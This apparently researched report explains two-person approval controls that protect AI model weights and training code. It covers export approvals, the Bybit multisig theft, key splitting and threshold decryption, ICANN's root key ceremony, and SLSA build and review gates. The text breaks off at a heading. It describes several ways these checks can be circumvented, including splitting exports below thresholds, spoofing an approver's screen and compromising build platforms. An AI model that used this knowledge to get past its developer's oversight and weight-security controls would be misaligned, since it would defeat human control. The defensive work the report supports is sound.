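Requiring a second person to approve checkpoint replacements would matter more without integrity checks. RAND recommends verifying weights with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hash helps only if the person who replaces the checkpoint cannot also replace the stored hash.

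Whether a change needs a second person also depends on whether it loosens or tightens a safeguard. Switching off a safety filter needs an approver, while switching on a stricter one does not, because the worst likely result is that some users are wrongly refused for an hour or two. Carlucci and colleagues found the opposite arrangement in the public record, where someone has stated authority to expand a deployment but nobody has stated authority to scale it back. Requiring two signatures to tighten a safeguard or to stop a system in an emergency makes this imbalance worse.

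Some operations are better removed from the system than made subject to a second person's approval. If the logging system cannot delete entries before they expire, early deletion needs no approval rule, although shortening the expiry period then becomes a sensitive operation.

Published practice overlaps with parts of the table. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press summary of OpenAI's 2024 post, reports that the company also required multi-party approval for infrastructure changes. For data centers in partner countries, OpenAI describes a review before deployment, because some models may carry risks incompatible with certain environments, but it does not specify how many people must agree.

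### Most reads of weights are made by machines

The table requires approval when a person reads raw weights, but software does nearly all of the reading. Each server that answers users loads the weights when it starts, and its chips read them again for every word or part of a word the model produces. Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings as activities that need direct access. Nobody could approve these reads one at a time, and an approver would learn nothing from reviewing the same request over and over.

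The approval therefore has to cover the program that reads the weights and the machine it runs on. An engineer submits a new version of the program, and a second person reviews it. After testing, the developer signs the approved version cryptographically, and the machines that hold weights will not run anything unsigned. This is why installing new code has its own row in the table. An approved service can read the weights any number of times.

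A signature on the code is not enough if someone can run a copy of the service on a machine they control. In the design Thiergart and colleagues propose, the manufacturer builds an identity key into each AI chip. When the chip starts up, it records which software it loaded and signs that record with a protected key. Before sending the chip sensitive data, the sender can check the record and refuse if the chip or its software is not on the approved list. The data arrives encrypted, and only the chip can decrypt it, so even an administrator of the surrounding server should be unable to read it.

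Current hardware falls short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection and code checks depend on a separate processor, and that commercial designs are not built to withstand physical attacks. Approved code can also contain a flaw that lets weights out, which is one reason to keep the limit on outgoing traffic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a stricter design for running finished models, with strongly separated systems and one-way hardware data links.

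If routine work goes through approved services, people need individual approval only when they work outside them, for instance to open a checkpoint directly while investigating a fault. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party rule for model weights that fits this division, since it applies to employees who need access. Each request requires a physical security key and a second party's authorization.

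### What the approvals cost

Suppose a developer requires approval for everything that touches model development and receives 400 requests a day. If each takes an approver five minutes, the total is 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, which is full-time work for more than four people. Requiring approval only for the table's one-approver operations would reduce this to roughly 20 requests, or 100 minutes. The quorum decisions are too rare to add much.

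Five minutes is more than enough to check why a colleague wants access to a server, but far too little to review reward code. If each of the table's eight daily training changes takes half an hour to read properly and the other 12 requests take five minutes each, reviewing the short list takes five hours a day. That is still a small fraction of 33 hours, and most of it is spent on training changes, where a hidden change could do lasting damage.

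Requesters also have to wait. If an approver takes 20 minutes to respond on average, 400 requests a day add up to about 133 hours of waiting, though people can do other work in the meantime. Approvers who face hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

There is little evidence from practice. In August 2026 OpenAI said that meeting higher security standards in the environments where it trains and evaluates models had taken substantial engineering work and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The statement covers many kinds of measures, so it doesn't show how much of the cost and delays came from approvals.

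### What a shorter list gives up

Cutting 400 requests to 20 means 380 operations happen without a second person reviewing them first. Most would have been harmless, but the developer loses some protection in at least four ways.

A person may stay below the threshold on each operation while their total goes well past it. If only exports of complete checkpoints need approval, an engineer can copy a whole checkpoint without approval by taking a tenth of it on ten occasions. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar weakness in AI chips, which lack a way to stop someone from combining individually authorized operations to extract data. Thresholds should therefore apply to the total amount of data a person has moved over weeks or months.

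Gradual change is also harder to see. Carlucci and colleagues observe that code review evaluates changes one at a time and does not assess their combined effect. Requiring approval for more changes doesn't fix this, but a short list of operations that require approval makes it worse because more changes get no review at all.

Work that is exempt from approval may later become important. An engineer can write a data filter without approval for a small experiment, and six months later a colleague may want to use it in the main training run. The exemption is safe only if the code then needs a full review, including the parts that have always worked.

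Finally, a list of two-person operations built around model weights leaves research ideas exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

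A developer could log the operations it exempts from the two-person rule and review a random few each week, which would recover some of the protection lost through the exemptions. Thiergart and colleagues allow similar sampling for outside data that an automated screen has flagged as suspicious. An organization can have people review all of that data or only a sample large enough to test the screen. Because the review happens after the operation, it would not stop the first theft.

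### Broad coverage or a few strict controls

The argument for broad coverage is that an attacker can choose which operation to exploit. If a developer protects only 20 operations, the attacker needs to find just one other that should have been protected. Anthropic took this position in 2023, when it called for two-party control over every system. It pointed to similar practices in manufacturing, food production, medical devices and finance, and said that large technology companies already used such controls widely. The reported Mythos Preview breach supports this view because it involved contractor access, which a short list tends to leave out.

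Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that protecting a few "crown jewels" will be enough for algorithmic insights. They mainly propose compartmentalization, which limits how much each person and system can see. Requiring a second person's approval whenever a researcher opens a document would do little about what the researcher remembers. Their work therefore supports restricting access broadly more than it supports requiring approvals broadly.

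Supporters of a short, strict list can reply that approvers' time is limited and that a developer should use it where an error is irreversible. Weights suit this approach unusually well because they are very large and the developer can force them through a few exits. Even Thiergart and colleagues do not apply their strictest rules everywhere. To preserve rapid experimentation, they let researchers run code without full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves that hold the weights. A developer that made every experiment wait for approval would face constant pressure to grant exceptions.

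Anthropic's 2025 account of its practice also looks more selective than its 2023 recommendation. Anthropic required additional reviews on "some changes" in the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and used its AI model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. It said it did this to maintain productivity. It also planned to reduce exceptions to and bypasses of its controls, so even these narrower requirements had gaps.

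The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by an approval. The 2023 proposal was for time-limited access, where one approval might cover an afternoon's work. A developer can practically require that across many systems. Approving each exact operation takes far more work, so it is practical only for a short list. A developer can do both by removing permanent access almost everywhere and requiring approval of the exact operation for the entries that score highest.

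How many operations need a second person depends on the threat. A thief has to move the weights out of the developer's systems, so a few strict controls on the exits can work even if the developer has misjudged other operations. A saboteur could introduce a harmful change through any dataset, reward function or evaluation that feeds the main run, and the developer cannot know in advance which one an insider would pick. A short list of operations is therefore the better choice for protecting weights from theft, but training changes need broad review, even though that is where review takes the most time.

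## Requiring approval to read, decrypt or export model weights

Developers who store weights encrypted have to control decryption and reading as well as export. Decrypting uses a key to turn the encrypted file into a usable one, and reading opens the usable file inside the protected environment. A rule that covers only the official export tool is easy to get around, because anyone who can decrypt the weights on a machine with an open network connection can send them out without that tool.

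### One export request from start to finish

Anthropic has published the outline of a system for approving access to model weights. A request to export weights, such as when an engineer has to send a checkpoint to a partner's data center, can follow the same steps.

The engineer starts with no access. To request it, she first proves her identity with a physical security key. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes keys that work only with specific web domains, so a fake login page cannot collect anything reusable. Her computer must also be a company-managed device that Anthropic has approved. The system rejects operations attempted from outside approved network locations, even if someone uses valid stolen credentials.

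She then writes a justification. An approver can't check one that says only "Needed for evaluation", so it should name the partner and the project and explain why a smaller or less capable model would not work.

When someone requests access to model weights, a second person has to authorize the request at that time. If a colleague had approved the access a month earlier, anyone who took over the requester's account today would inherit that approval. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the approver as a second employee and applying the rule to "other sensitive resources" as well as weights. It redacted part of the entry for public safety.

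The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful but does not involve a second person. An hour is still long enough to steal the weights, even though Anthropic describes its models' weights as several terabytes. Expiry therefore does little to prevent a fast export unless the developer also limits outgoing traffic.

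According to Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections, outside partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, protection against insiders, and approval for access to deployed models. When a partner's data center is involved, the engineer's request should also include evidence that the partner has these controls.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the system: taking over one account is less likely to expose the weights, and security staff have less to monitor when fewer people have access at any moment. Both reasons fit the scope of ASL-3, which left out employees who can request access. Anthropic's own description is good evidence that the design is workable, but weak evidence of how well it performs.

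### Tying the approval to one transfer

For exports, the approver should approve one specific transfer rather than a period of access. The request then needs to include at least the following:

| Part of the request | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The file's hash | Swapping in a different file after approval |
| The destination's own encryption key | Sending the copy somewhere else, or reading it on the way |
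| A start and end time | Saving the approval for a quieter day |
| A number that works once | Running the same approved transfer twice |
| The names of two different people | Approving one's own request |

An approval should identify the weights by their hash, not just by filename. If the approver agrees only to the export of "checkpoint-41", the engineer can afterwards put a more capable model under that name and export it.

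After the approver digitally signs the whole request, a dedicated export service checks that two different people have signed, recalculates the file's hash, checks the time, and marks the request number as used. It then encrypts the checkpoint so that only the destination can open it, and sends it. If anything differs from the signed request, the service stops. The engineer never handles the decrypted weights, which is the main advantage over giving her two hours of access and trusting her to copy only one file.

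The service should also write a log that neither the requester nor the approver can edit. Before the transfer starts, it should send each entry to a separate system that a different team runs, so that anyone who blocks the log also blocks the export. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, which makes a later deletion visible. An administrator who controls the entire log could still rewrite it and recalculate every hash. If the developer regularly gives the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as an auditor, that person can tell if earlier entries have changed.

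The log should also record refused requests. An engineer who asks four colleagues in turn until one agrees may have a good reason, but someone should ask what it is.

### Three signatures on the wrong transaction

An approver can follow every step and still approve a theft if the screen misstates what is being approved. On February 21, 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit using valid approvals from its own signers. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible.

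Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three signatures. Its signers viewed and signed transactions through a web page that belonged to an outside provider, Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the altered code. The attackers had broken into the computer of one of the provider's developers and used it to change the page, which still worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

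When a Bybit signer went to approve a routine transfer, the attackers' code saved the real details and replaced them with the attackers' own transaction. It sent that transaction to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key. After the person signed, the code restored the original details, attached the new signature, and passed both on to the other signers. Rivas and colleagues infer that those signers also saw the intended transfer on the page, but they could not confirm this because attackers who controlled the page could have changed the display in other ways.

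The substituted transaction changed a stored address that determined which program controlled the wallet, but did not itself move any money. Once the attackers had the signatures, they submitted the transaction, which put their own program in control, and then they emptied the wallet.

Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to the provider's cloud storage. The code disappeared from there two minutes after the attack, but investigators found the altered version in a Chrome browser's cache.

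The signers had another chance to notice on their hardware devices, but the transaction details were very hard to read. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that they approved the transaction blindly, without verifying its full details on the device. In the reconstruction by Rivas and colleagues, the differences were an unfamiliar address, a long string of code, and an operation type of 1 where a plain transfer would have 0. The 1 let an outside program run with the wallet's authority. Even a signer who knew this might not have objected, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type on January 14.

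Rivas and colleagues also think the signers trusted the page too readily, but they advise designers to expect people to sign things they cannot read. For anyone building an approval system, that advice seems more useful than the criticism. The three signatures gave little more protection than one would have, because every signer relied on the same page, and the attackers could change it by breaking into just one developer's computer.

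### Showing the approver what will really run

The remedies that Rivas and colleagues suggest for wallets carry over quite well to weight exports.

One safeguard is to allow fewer kinds of operation. Bybit's wallet could run arbitrary programs, although the exchange mostly needed plain transfers. A wallet limited to transfers could have shown each signer a readable amount and recipient. Similarly, an export service should accept only a file and a destination. If it accepts scripts, the approver may see only a harmless name such as "run export job", while the script does something else or starts a second script that the approver never sees.

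The approver also needs a screen that the requester cannot alter. Rivas and colleagues note that a hardware wallet with a readable display can protect a signer even when the laptop is fully compromised. A developer can have the approval service generate the description from the exact data that the approver will sign, and show it on a separate device. Changes to the display code should also need a second person's approval, since whoever controls that code can mislead every approver.

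Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed rules. For weights, the service could block exports to any destination not on an approved list, even if the signers had approved them. Adding a destination to the list would then need the same approval as an export. At Bybit, a rule against unfamiliar programs might have stopped the transaction after all three people had missed the problem.

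Finally, the system has to check that each signature matches the details that accompany it. The wallet provider's server apparently accepted a mismatch, and the provider has since added a check. That check would have stopped this version of the attack, though attackers who controlled the page might well have found another way to hide the substitution.

### Splitting a key by hand

Approval software can enforce a two-person rule, but an administrator of that software may be able to change the rule or use the decryption key directly. Splitting the key makes the rule harder to bypass, because no single person has enough information to decrypt anything.

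Shamir's scheme uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the line undetermined. Suppose the secret key is 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x (modulo 17).

"Modulo 17" means that the count returns to 0 after 16, so 17 becomes 0 and 22 becomes 5. The secret is the value at x = 0. Each holder receives the value at one other point:

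- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 12.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 17, which becomes 0.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 22, which becomes 5.

Any two holders can recover the secret. Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 0 − 12 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. They then go back one step from x = 1 to get the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope from 5 − 0, then go back two steps from x = 2 to get 0 − 10 = −10, which is also 7 modulo 17. The shares of holders 1 and 3 differ by −7, which is 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so the slope is again 5.

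One share reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 12, modulo 17. If the secret were 3, the slope would be 9. If the secret were 16, the slope would be 13, because 29 becomes 12 when reduced modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random from all 17 values, so seeing the share makes each secret no more likely than it was before.

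Without the modulo step, a single share would reveal something about the secret. In ordinary arithmetic, holder 2's share would be 17, and holder 2 would know that this equals the secret plus twice a whole number. The secret would then have to be odd, which rules out half the possibilities. Real systems use a prime number far larger than 17, because anyone could guess a secret with only 17 possible values. To require three holders instead of two, these systems replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

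Basic secret sharing does not detect a false share. If holder 3 submits 6 instead of 5, holders 1 and 3 calculate a secret of 15. The decryption fails, and they cannot tell from the numbers which of them submitted the false share. Verifiable secret sharing, an extension of the basic scheme, lets the holders check each share before they use it.

### Using a key without rebuilding it

The basic scheme is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because some computer then contains the whole key and anyone who controls that computer can copy it. The thief can then decrypt every file the key protects without asking the holders again. The computer that first split the key has the same problem. Malware on either computer could steal the key even if the holders are careful and keep their shares in separate safes.

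A hardware security module avoids this by keeping the complete key inside the device. Each holder has a smart card or similar token, and the module uses the key only after enough holders have authorized it, then outputs only the result of the operation. Developers commonly encrypt each large file with its own file key and encrypt those file keys with a master key. The module can then decrypt one checkpoint's file key without exposing the master key or any other checkpoint.

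This arrangement depends on the module enforcing its rule. An administrator who can change "three of five" to "one of five" can make it possible for one person to unlock a file, so changes to the rule need at least the same quorum. Some organizations destroy the administrator keys. The module also cannot check why the holders want a file unlocked. If their screens misrepresent the request, as Bybit's did, the holders may approve unlocking the wrong file, and the module will unlock it.

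With threshold decryption, the complete key does not even have to exist anywhere. Each holder's machine performs part of the decryption with its own share, and a program combines the partial results.

In some encryption systems, decryption means taking a public number C that comes with the encrypted file and raising it to a secret power. Let that power be 7, and choose the system's arithmetic so that powers repeat every 17 steps, which makes C²⁴ the same as C⁷. Holder 1 calculates C¹² and holder 3 calculates C⁵, each on a separate machine. The combining program raises holder 1's result to the 10th power and holder 3's to the 8th, then multiplies them:

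(C¹²)¹⁰ × (C⁵)⁸ = C¹⁶⁰ = C⁷,

because 160 is nine times 17, plus 7. The multipliers 10 and 8 depend only on which two holders take part, so they can be public. The program ends up with C⁷, which unlocks this one file. With numbers of realistic size, it cannot work backwards from C⁷ to the secret power 7.

The holders can also create the key together, so that no computer has to split it at the start. Each holder chooses a random line and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points received, and the sum is that holder's share of a key nobody has seen.

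For most developers a hardware module is the easier choice, since it is a finished product and the holders only have to present their cards. Threshold decryption protects better against an attacker who might defeat one manufacturer's device, because the attacker would have to break into several machines, but it takes more engineering to build and more skill to check. A developer can combine the two by having each holder keep a share in a separate module.

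Both methods still release the file key, and whoever controls the computer that receives it can decrypt that checkpoint. The developer should therefore send the key directly to the export service, not to the engineer who made the request.

### How many holders to have

A quorum has to be large enough to resist theft and small enough to assemble. Suppose each holder is available 90 percent of the time, and has a 5 percent chance of being compromised over some period, independently of the others. With a 2-of-3 rule, the chance that enough holders are available is

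3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two are available, and the second covers the case in which all three are. Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 and 0.1 with 0.95 gives the chance that an attacker has compromised enough of them. The same method gives the other rows.

| Rule | Enough holders available | Enough holders compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90.0% | 5.00% |
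| 2 of 2 | 81.0% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.26% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 reduces failures to assemble a quorum from about one request in 36 to one in 117, and cuts the chance of compromise by a factor of six. However, three people instead of two have to spend time on each request. Adding holders without raising the threshold is a poor way to gain availability because it gives an attacker more people to choose from, as the 2-of-5 row shows. Under a strict 2-of-2 rule, work stops when either holder is on holiday, and one lost share can make the key unrecoverable.

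If the requester is also a holder and cannot approve their own request, a 3-of-5 rule requires three of the remaining four holders to be available, and the chance of that is only 94.8 percent. Developers should choose holders who rarely make requests or appoint a sixth holder.

The assumption that compromises are independent matters even more, and Bybit's signers, who all used one page, show how badly it can fail.

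A thief can collect shares over time, stealing one this year and another next year, whereas an absent holder eventually comes back. Holders can limit this risk by refreshing their shares. In the small example, they add a random line that passes through 0, such as 3x. The shares 12, 0 and 5 become 15, 6 and 14, while the secret is still 7. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one calculates a secret of 1 instead of 7. The holders must destroy the old shares, though, because any two of them still recover the key.

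### The internet's root key

A quorum of this kind has protected the root key of the internet's domain name system since 2010. The system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the system's answers, and the chain of signatures begins with the root key. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates the system, keeps that key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia.

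Under the arrangement ICANN set up in 2010, each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet's technical community who do not work for ICANN. Three of the seven must take part before a module will use the key. Each officer has a physical key to a deposit box that contains smart cards for the module, and ICANN staff control the room and the safes, so neither group can act without the other. Seven other volunteers hold parts of a recovery key for the backups, and five of them would be needed to use it.

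The officers and staff meet about four times a year to sign the working keys for the coming months with the root key. The ceremony follows a published script, and ICANN streams it online. Verisign, a separate company, prepares the signing request. Before anyone signs, the participants calculate the request's hash on a laptop that has no hard drive or network connection, and Verisign's representative confirms that it matches. This verifies that the module is about to sign what Verisign sent, a check that Bybit lacked.

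On the arithmetic above, at least three of seven officers would be available 99.98 percent of the time. That arithmetic leaves out the causes of the 2020 disruptions. In February a safe's lock failed, and a locksmith had to drill it open, which delayed the ceremony by several days. In April the pandemic kept officers from traveling, so some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who held a smaller ceremony and produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. For that day, ICANN's staff physically held keys that the rule normally leaves with outsiders.

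An AI developer could copy much of this for its rarest operations, such as authorizing a new data center to decrypt weights, but it would be far too slow for engineers' daily requests. A more basic difference is that the root key can stay inside its module while producing signatures that are meant to be public, whereas decrypting weights produces the secret that a thief wants.

### After the weights are decrypted

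Splitting a key protects weights in storage and in transit, because someone who steals a disk or backup cannot decrypt the weights without a quorum of key holders. This is particularly useful for large transfers, which would go on encrypted physical media under the SL5 draft, because the key holders do not have to travel with the drive.

A running model is different because it is far too large to run inside a hardware security module, and the chips that run it need the unencrypted weights. Even in the design that Thiergart and colleagues propose, where only the AI chip can decrypt the data, the weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory during computation, so the draft calls for physical tamper protection around that memory. On an ordinary server with weaker protection, an administrator may be able to copy the weights from memory without using a key, in which case the key holders would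 receive no request and nothing unusual would appear in the approval log.

People cannot approve every decryption, for the same reason they cannot approve every read, so approved programs on approved machines have to obtain keys automatically. The quorum should decide which programs and machines may obtain keys this way, and approve the rare cases where a person needs the key directly.

Developers need to control where weights can be sent while they are in use. In its May 2025 announcement of ASL-3, Anthropic described its limits on outgoing traffic as preliminary. It aimed to lower them until even a thief who had broken into much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. Anthropic's 2026 risk report also describes cloud storage rules that prevent anyone from writing weights outside its security perimeter. The company has also said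 it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

RAND's 2026 design for inference data centers relies on a similar separation and uses formal verification (mathematical proof) to check the protocols that pass data between its partitions. Few developers could build this soon, but any developer can decide which tools count as access to weights. A debugger attached to a server running a model can show the contents of the server's memory, and so can the file a program saves when it crashes. An engineer who wants to attach a debugger to a machine that holds weights, or read a crash file from one, should need the same approval as an engineer who asks to open the checkpoint.

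## Enforcing review of code, training and deployment changes

An export service's two-signature check is enforced by code, so an engineer who can change that code without a colleague's agreement can remove the check. The same risk applies to safety filters, training scripts and the approval system itself. A developer must therefore ensure that nobody can put new code, a new model or a new prompt into use alone.

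Two public documents describe how to enforce review for ordinary software in enough detail to copy. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between the programmer and the user. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company keeps unreviewed code out of production. Borg is the system that starts and supervises programs across Google's data centers. The documents overlap because Google contributed the main ideas of Binary Authorization to SLSA.

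### One change, from a laptop to a running model

When an engineer edits the program that loads model weights onto the servers that answer users, she saves the change as a commit, which records an author's name. Git, the most common tool for tracking code, accepts any name the user enters, so AI developers should require engineers to sign commits with a cryptographic key. In 2025 Anthropic made signed commits mandatory in the repositories that contain its model weights and security infrastructure. A signature shows whose key signed the change, but not whether anyone else has read it.

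She then submits the commit to the shared repository as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the main version of the code. The main version is a protected branch, which accepts changes only under rules the developer has set. One rule requires a colleague to read and approve the change. At Google, most source code needs approval from at least one engineer other than the author, and the owners of a system must approve changes to it.

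A build service turns the approved source code into a program that servers can run. It fetches the code directly from the protected branch and works in an isolated environment that the engineer cannot access. It also writes a signed record of the program's origin, called provenance, which lists the exact source version, the other components and settings used in the build, and the hash of the finished program. If anyone alters the program later, its hash will no longer match the one in the record.

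When someone tries to run the program in production, a deployment gate performs the last check. It verifies the record's signature and compares the record's contents with a policy. For the weight loader, the policy might require code from the main branch of one named repository, built by the official build service. If the engineer submits a copy she built on her laptop, the gate blocks it, even if she has permission to deploy programs.

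Each program on Google's Borg system runs under a service identity, which determines what data it can get from other systems. Borg's central controller issues the cryptographic credentials for that identity only after the program passes this check. An AI developer could likewise release decryption keys only to approved programs.

### What SLSA's two-party level requires

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a "Source track" to the existing levels for builds (SLSA, 2025). Level 1 of the new track requires version control, Level 2 a reliable history of changes, and Level 3 technical enforcement of the organization's chosen rules. Level 4, the highest, requires two-party review. At this level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers, which is useful when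 the author is an outsider.

The approval applies only to the final version, so if the author edits the change during the review, someone has to review the edits too. It also applies only to one repository and branch. If a colleague approved code for an experimental copy of the project, moving it into the production branch requires a new approval. The reviewer must also be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do, which Bybit's signers could not.

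In April 2025, while the specification was still a draft, SLSA (2025) explained that the project had put off two-party review because participants could not agree on whether to include it. They returned to it after their threat analysis identified it as the strongest control against many ways of tampering with source code. A small project may have no second person to review changes, so placing the requirement at the top level allows a project with one maintainer to reach the lower levels. This limitation does not apply to a large AI developer, which has other staff who can review changes.

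According to SLSA, its specification does not currently address collusion between two trusted people, harmful code that looks innocent, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them. Reaching Level 4 therefore shows that two people agreed to each change, but not how carefully they reviewed it.

The specification is also inconsistent about automated accounts. Its requirements allow an organization to permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside software libraries, from two-party review. But its threat analysis calls for two people to review even a robot's changes, because an attacker who takes over an exempt robot can submit code alone. For repositories that affect weights or training, a developer should follow the stricter advice. If it does exempt a robot, it should at least confirm that nobody can change the robot's code without review.

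SLSA defines a machine-readable summary of the level that each version of the code has reached, which developers can use to automate these checks, but the listed values stop at Level 3, presumably by oversight. Organizations can add their own properties to the format, so a developer can still use it to record two-party review.

### Settings for the repository

Code-hosting platforms can enforce most of these rules, but only if someone turns them on. *Requirements Mapping*, which documents a tool for checking GitHub repositories against SLSA, lists five settings for Level 4. The repository must require pull requests, at least one approval, review by the owners of the affected code, and approval of the most recent edit, and it must cancel approvals after new commits. The document's table combines these settings with fixes from SLSA's threat analysis.

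| Setting | Defect it closes |
|---|---|
| Accept changes to the main branch only through pull requests | An engineer can write to the branch directly |
| Require approval from someone other than the author | Authors can approve their own work |
| Cancel approvals when anyone edits the change | A colleague approves one version and another goes in |
| Require a second person to approve the latest edit | A reviewer can add code to a colleague's proposal and then approve it |
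| Require named owners to approve critical files | A colleague who does not know the code can approve it |
| Apply the rules to administrators | An administrator can skip review |
| Set the rules above the level of the single repository, and review changes to them | A repository's administrator can switch a rule off for a few minutes |
| Prevent anyone from rewriting history or moving release labels | Someone can erase a change, or attach an approved label to different code |
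| Merge each reviewed change as a single commit | Intermediate commits can contain code that the reviewer's summary leaves out |
| Allow no exemptions by file type | Code in a file labeled as documentation goes in unreviewed |

The setting for the latest edit is easy to overlook. If one engineer opens a pull request and a second engineer adds a few lines and then approves it, the record shows an author and a different approver, as the rule requires, but only the second engineer has read the added lines.

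Named owners are most useful for a few files, including the code that checks signatures, the reward code, and the settings for main training runs. The file that lists the owners needs an owner too. Otherwise an engineer could add a friend to the list with any colleague's approval, and the friend could approve changes to the critical files. Anthropic has assigned teams as owners of what it calls critical paths, though it has not published which files those are.

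Administrators are harder to constrain because somebody has to be able to change the rules. An older version of the SLSA specification recommends setting the rules at the organization level, where the administrator of a single repository cannot change them. The organization's own administrators still can, so a developer can store the rules in a reviewed file and have an automated service apply the approved version. Google similarly treats any new or modified deployment policy as a code change that needs review. Using one of the few accounts that could override the service should require a quorum, as other changes to the approval rules do.

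SLSA also requires evidence that each rule stayed on continuously. If a rule lapses, the organization can claim its protection again only from a new starting version of the code. An auditor who finds that the record restarted can ask who switched the rule off and which changes went in while it was off.

None of these settings helps if one person controls two accounts that can each count toward approval. SLSA describes the common case as an employee who also controls a bot that can contribute or review code. The developer should keep a list of who can control each bot, and either bar bots from contributing and approving or require more human reviewers when a bot takes part.

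### Why reviewed source code is not enough

In December 2020, the public learned that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, a company that makes software for managing computer networks. By SLSA's account, they compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behavior during each build. SolarWinds' engineers could have reviewed every line in the repository without finding the malicious code, because the implant added it after the review stage. The company signed the finished updates and distributed them to thousands of customers. The signature correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds, but it was no evidence that they matched the source code.

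SLSA's build levels address this gap between source and product. Level 1 requires a record of origin but does not protect it against forgery. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, so an engineer can no longer build the program on a workstation and write the record herself. Level 3 isolates builds from one another and prevents a build's instructions from accessing the signing key. An engineer who puts malicious instructions in her own build should be unable to forge its record or interfere with a colleague's build.

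Even Level 3 depends on an uncompromised build platform. An attacker who fully controls the platform and its signing key could make it sign a false record. SLSA claims only that its higher levels would have made an attack like the one on SolarWinds harder. It recommends protecting build platforms with measures such as two-person approval for infrastructure changes and logs of administrators' actions.

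A developer can add a stronger check by building the same source code on two platforms with different administrators and comparing the hashes. An attacker would then have to compromise both platforms in the same way. The comparison works only if identical source always produces an identical file, and many builds don't, for minor reasons such as writing the current time into the program. Making every build reproducible would be a large project, but it is much more manageable for just the export service, the weight loader and the gate itself, which are the programs an attacker would gain the most from altering.

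SLSA's *Current activities* describes a draft track for detecting tampering with build machines. The platform would use hardware to measure each machine's starting state and compare it with known good values. The SL5 draft proposes a similar check for AI chips before they receive weights.

These records have no effect on what runs unless a gate checks them before a program starts. Engineers at the payments company Block point out that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, does not by default check where a program came from. It will run a program that the company's own build service did not make, or one that someone substituted after the build. Block had to add its own check of signatures and records.

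### Running the gate every day

Google's default policy has three requirements. The gate must be able to trace a program to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified place in the official repository. Any configuration supplied at deployment must have gone through the same review as the code. This last requirement matters because many programs have options that change what they do. If an engineer could turn off logging or raise a transfer limit when starting the export service, she could defeat its protections without changing the reviewed code.

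A separate process rechecks running programs at least once a day. It can find programs that no longer meet an updated policy, or that somebody started under the emergency procedure. It notifies the owners, who have to fix the problem. A developer might reasonably also withdraw the credentials of programs that can read weights if the owners do not respond within an hour.

Google's gate allows a looser policy for services without access to sensitive data. A few other services have approved exceptions, some of which turn the gate off entirely. Anyone judging a similar system should ask how many services have exceptions and whether any of those services can reach model weights.

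*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than 4 billion containers a week, each a program packaged with the files it needs. As with machine reads of weights, people approve the code once, and the gate checks the record at every launch.

Google first ran the gate in dry-run mode, recording violations without blocking anything. Lees and Chuvakin say this revealed existing problems, but the operations staff spent more time fixing violations than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically enforces the rules after only a brief trial. Lees and Chuvakin still recommend that organizations new to this start with a dry run, then require the official build system's signature on every production program, and add further checks later. An AI developer could follow the same order. The signature requirement alone would keep programs built on an engineer's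 laptop out of production.

These descriptions of Google's system come from Google, which sells a version of the gate to cloud customers. They are good evidence that a very large company can run such a gate, but they include no figures for how often it blocks a harmful change, how many insiders it has stopped or how often employees get around it.

### Treating a training run as a build

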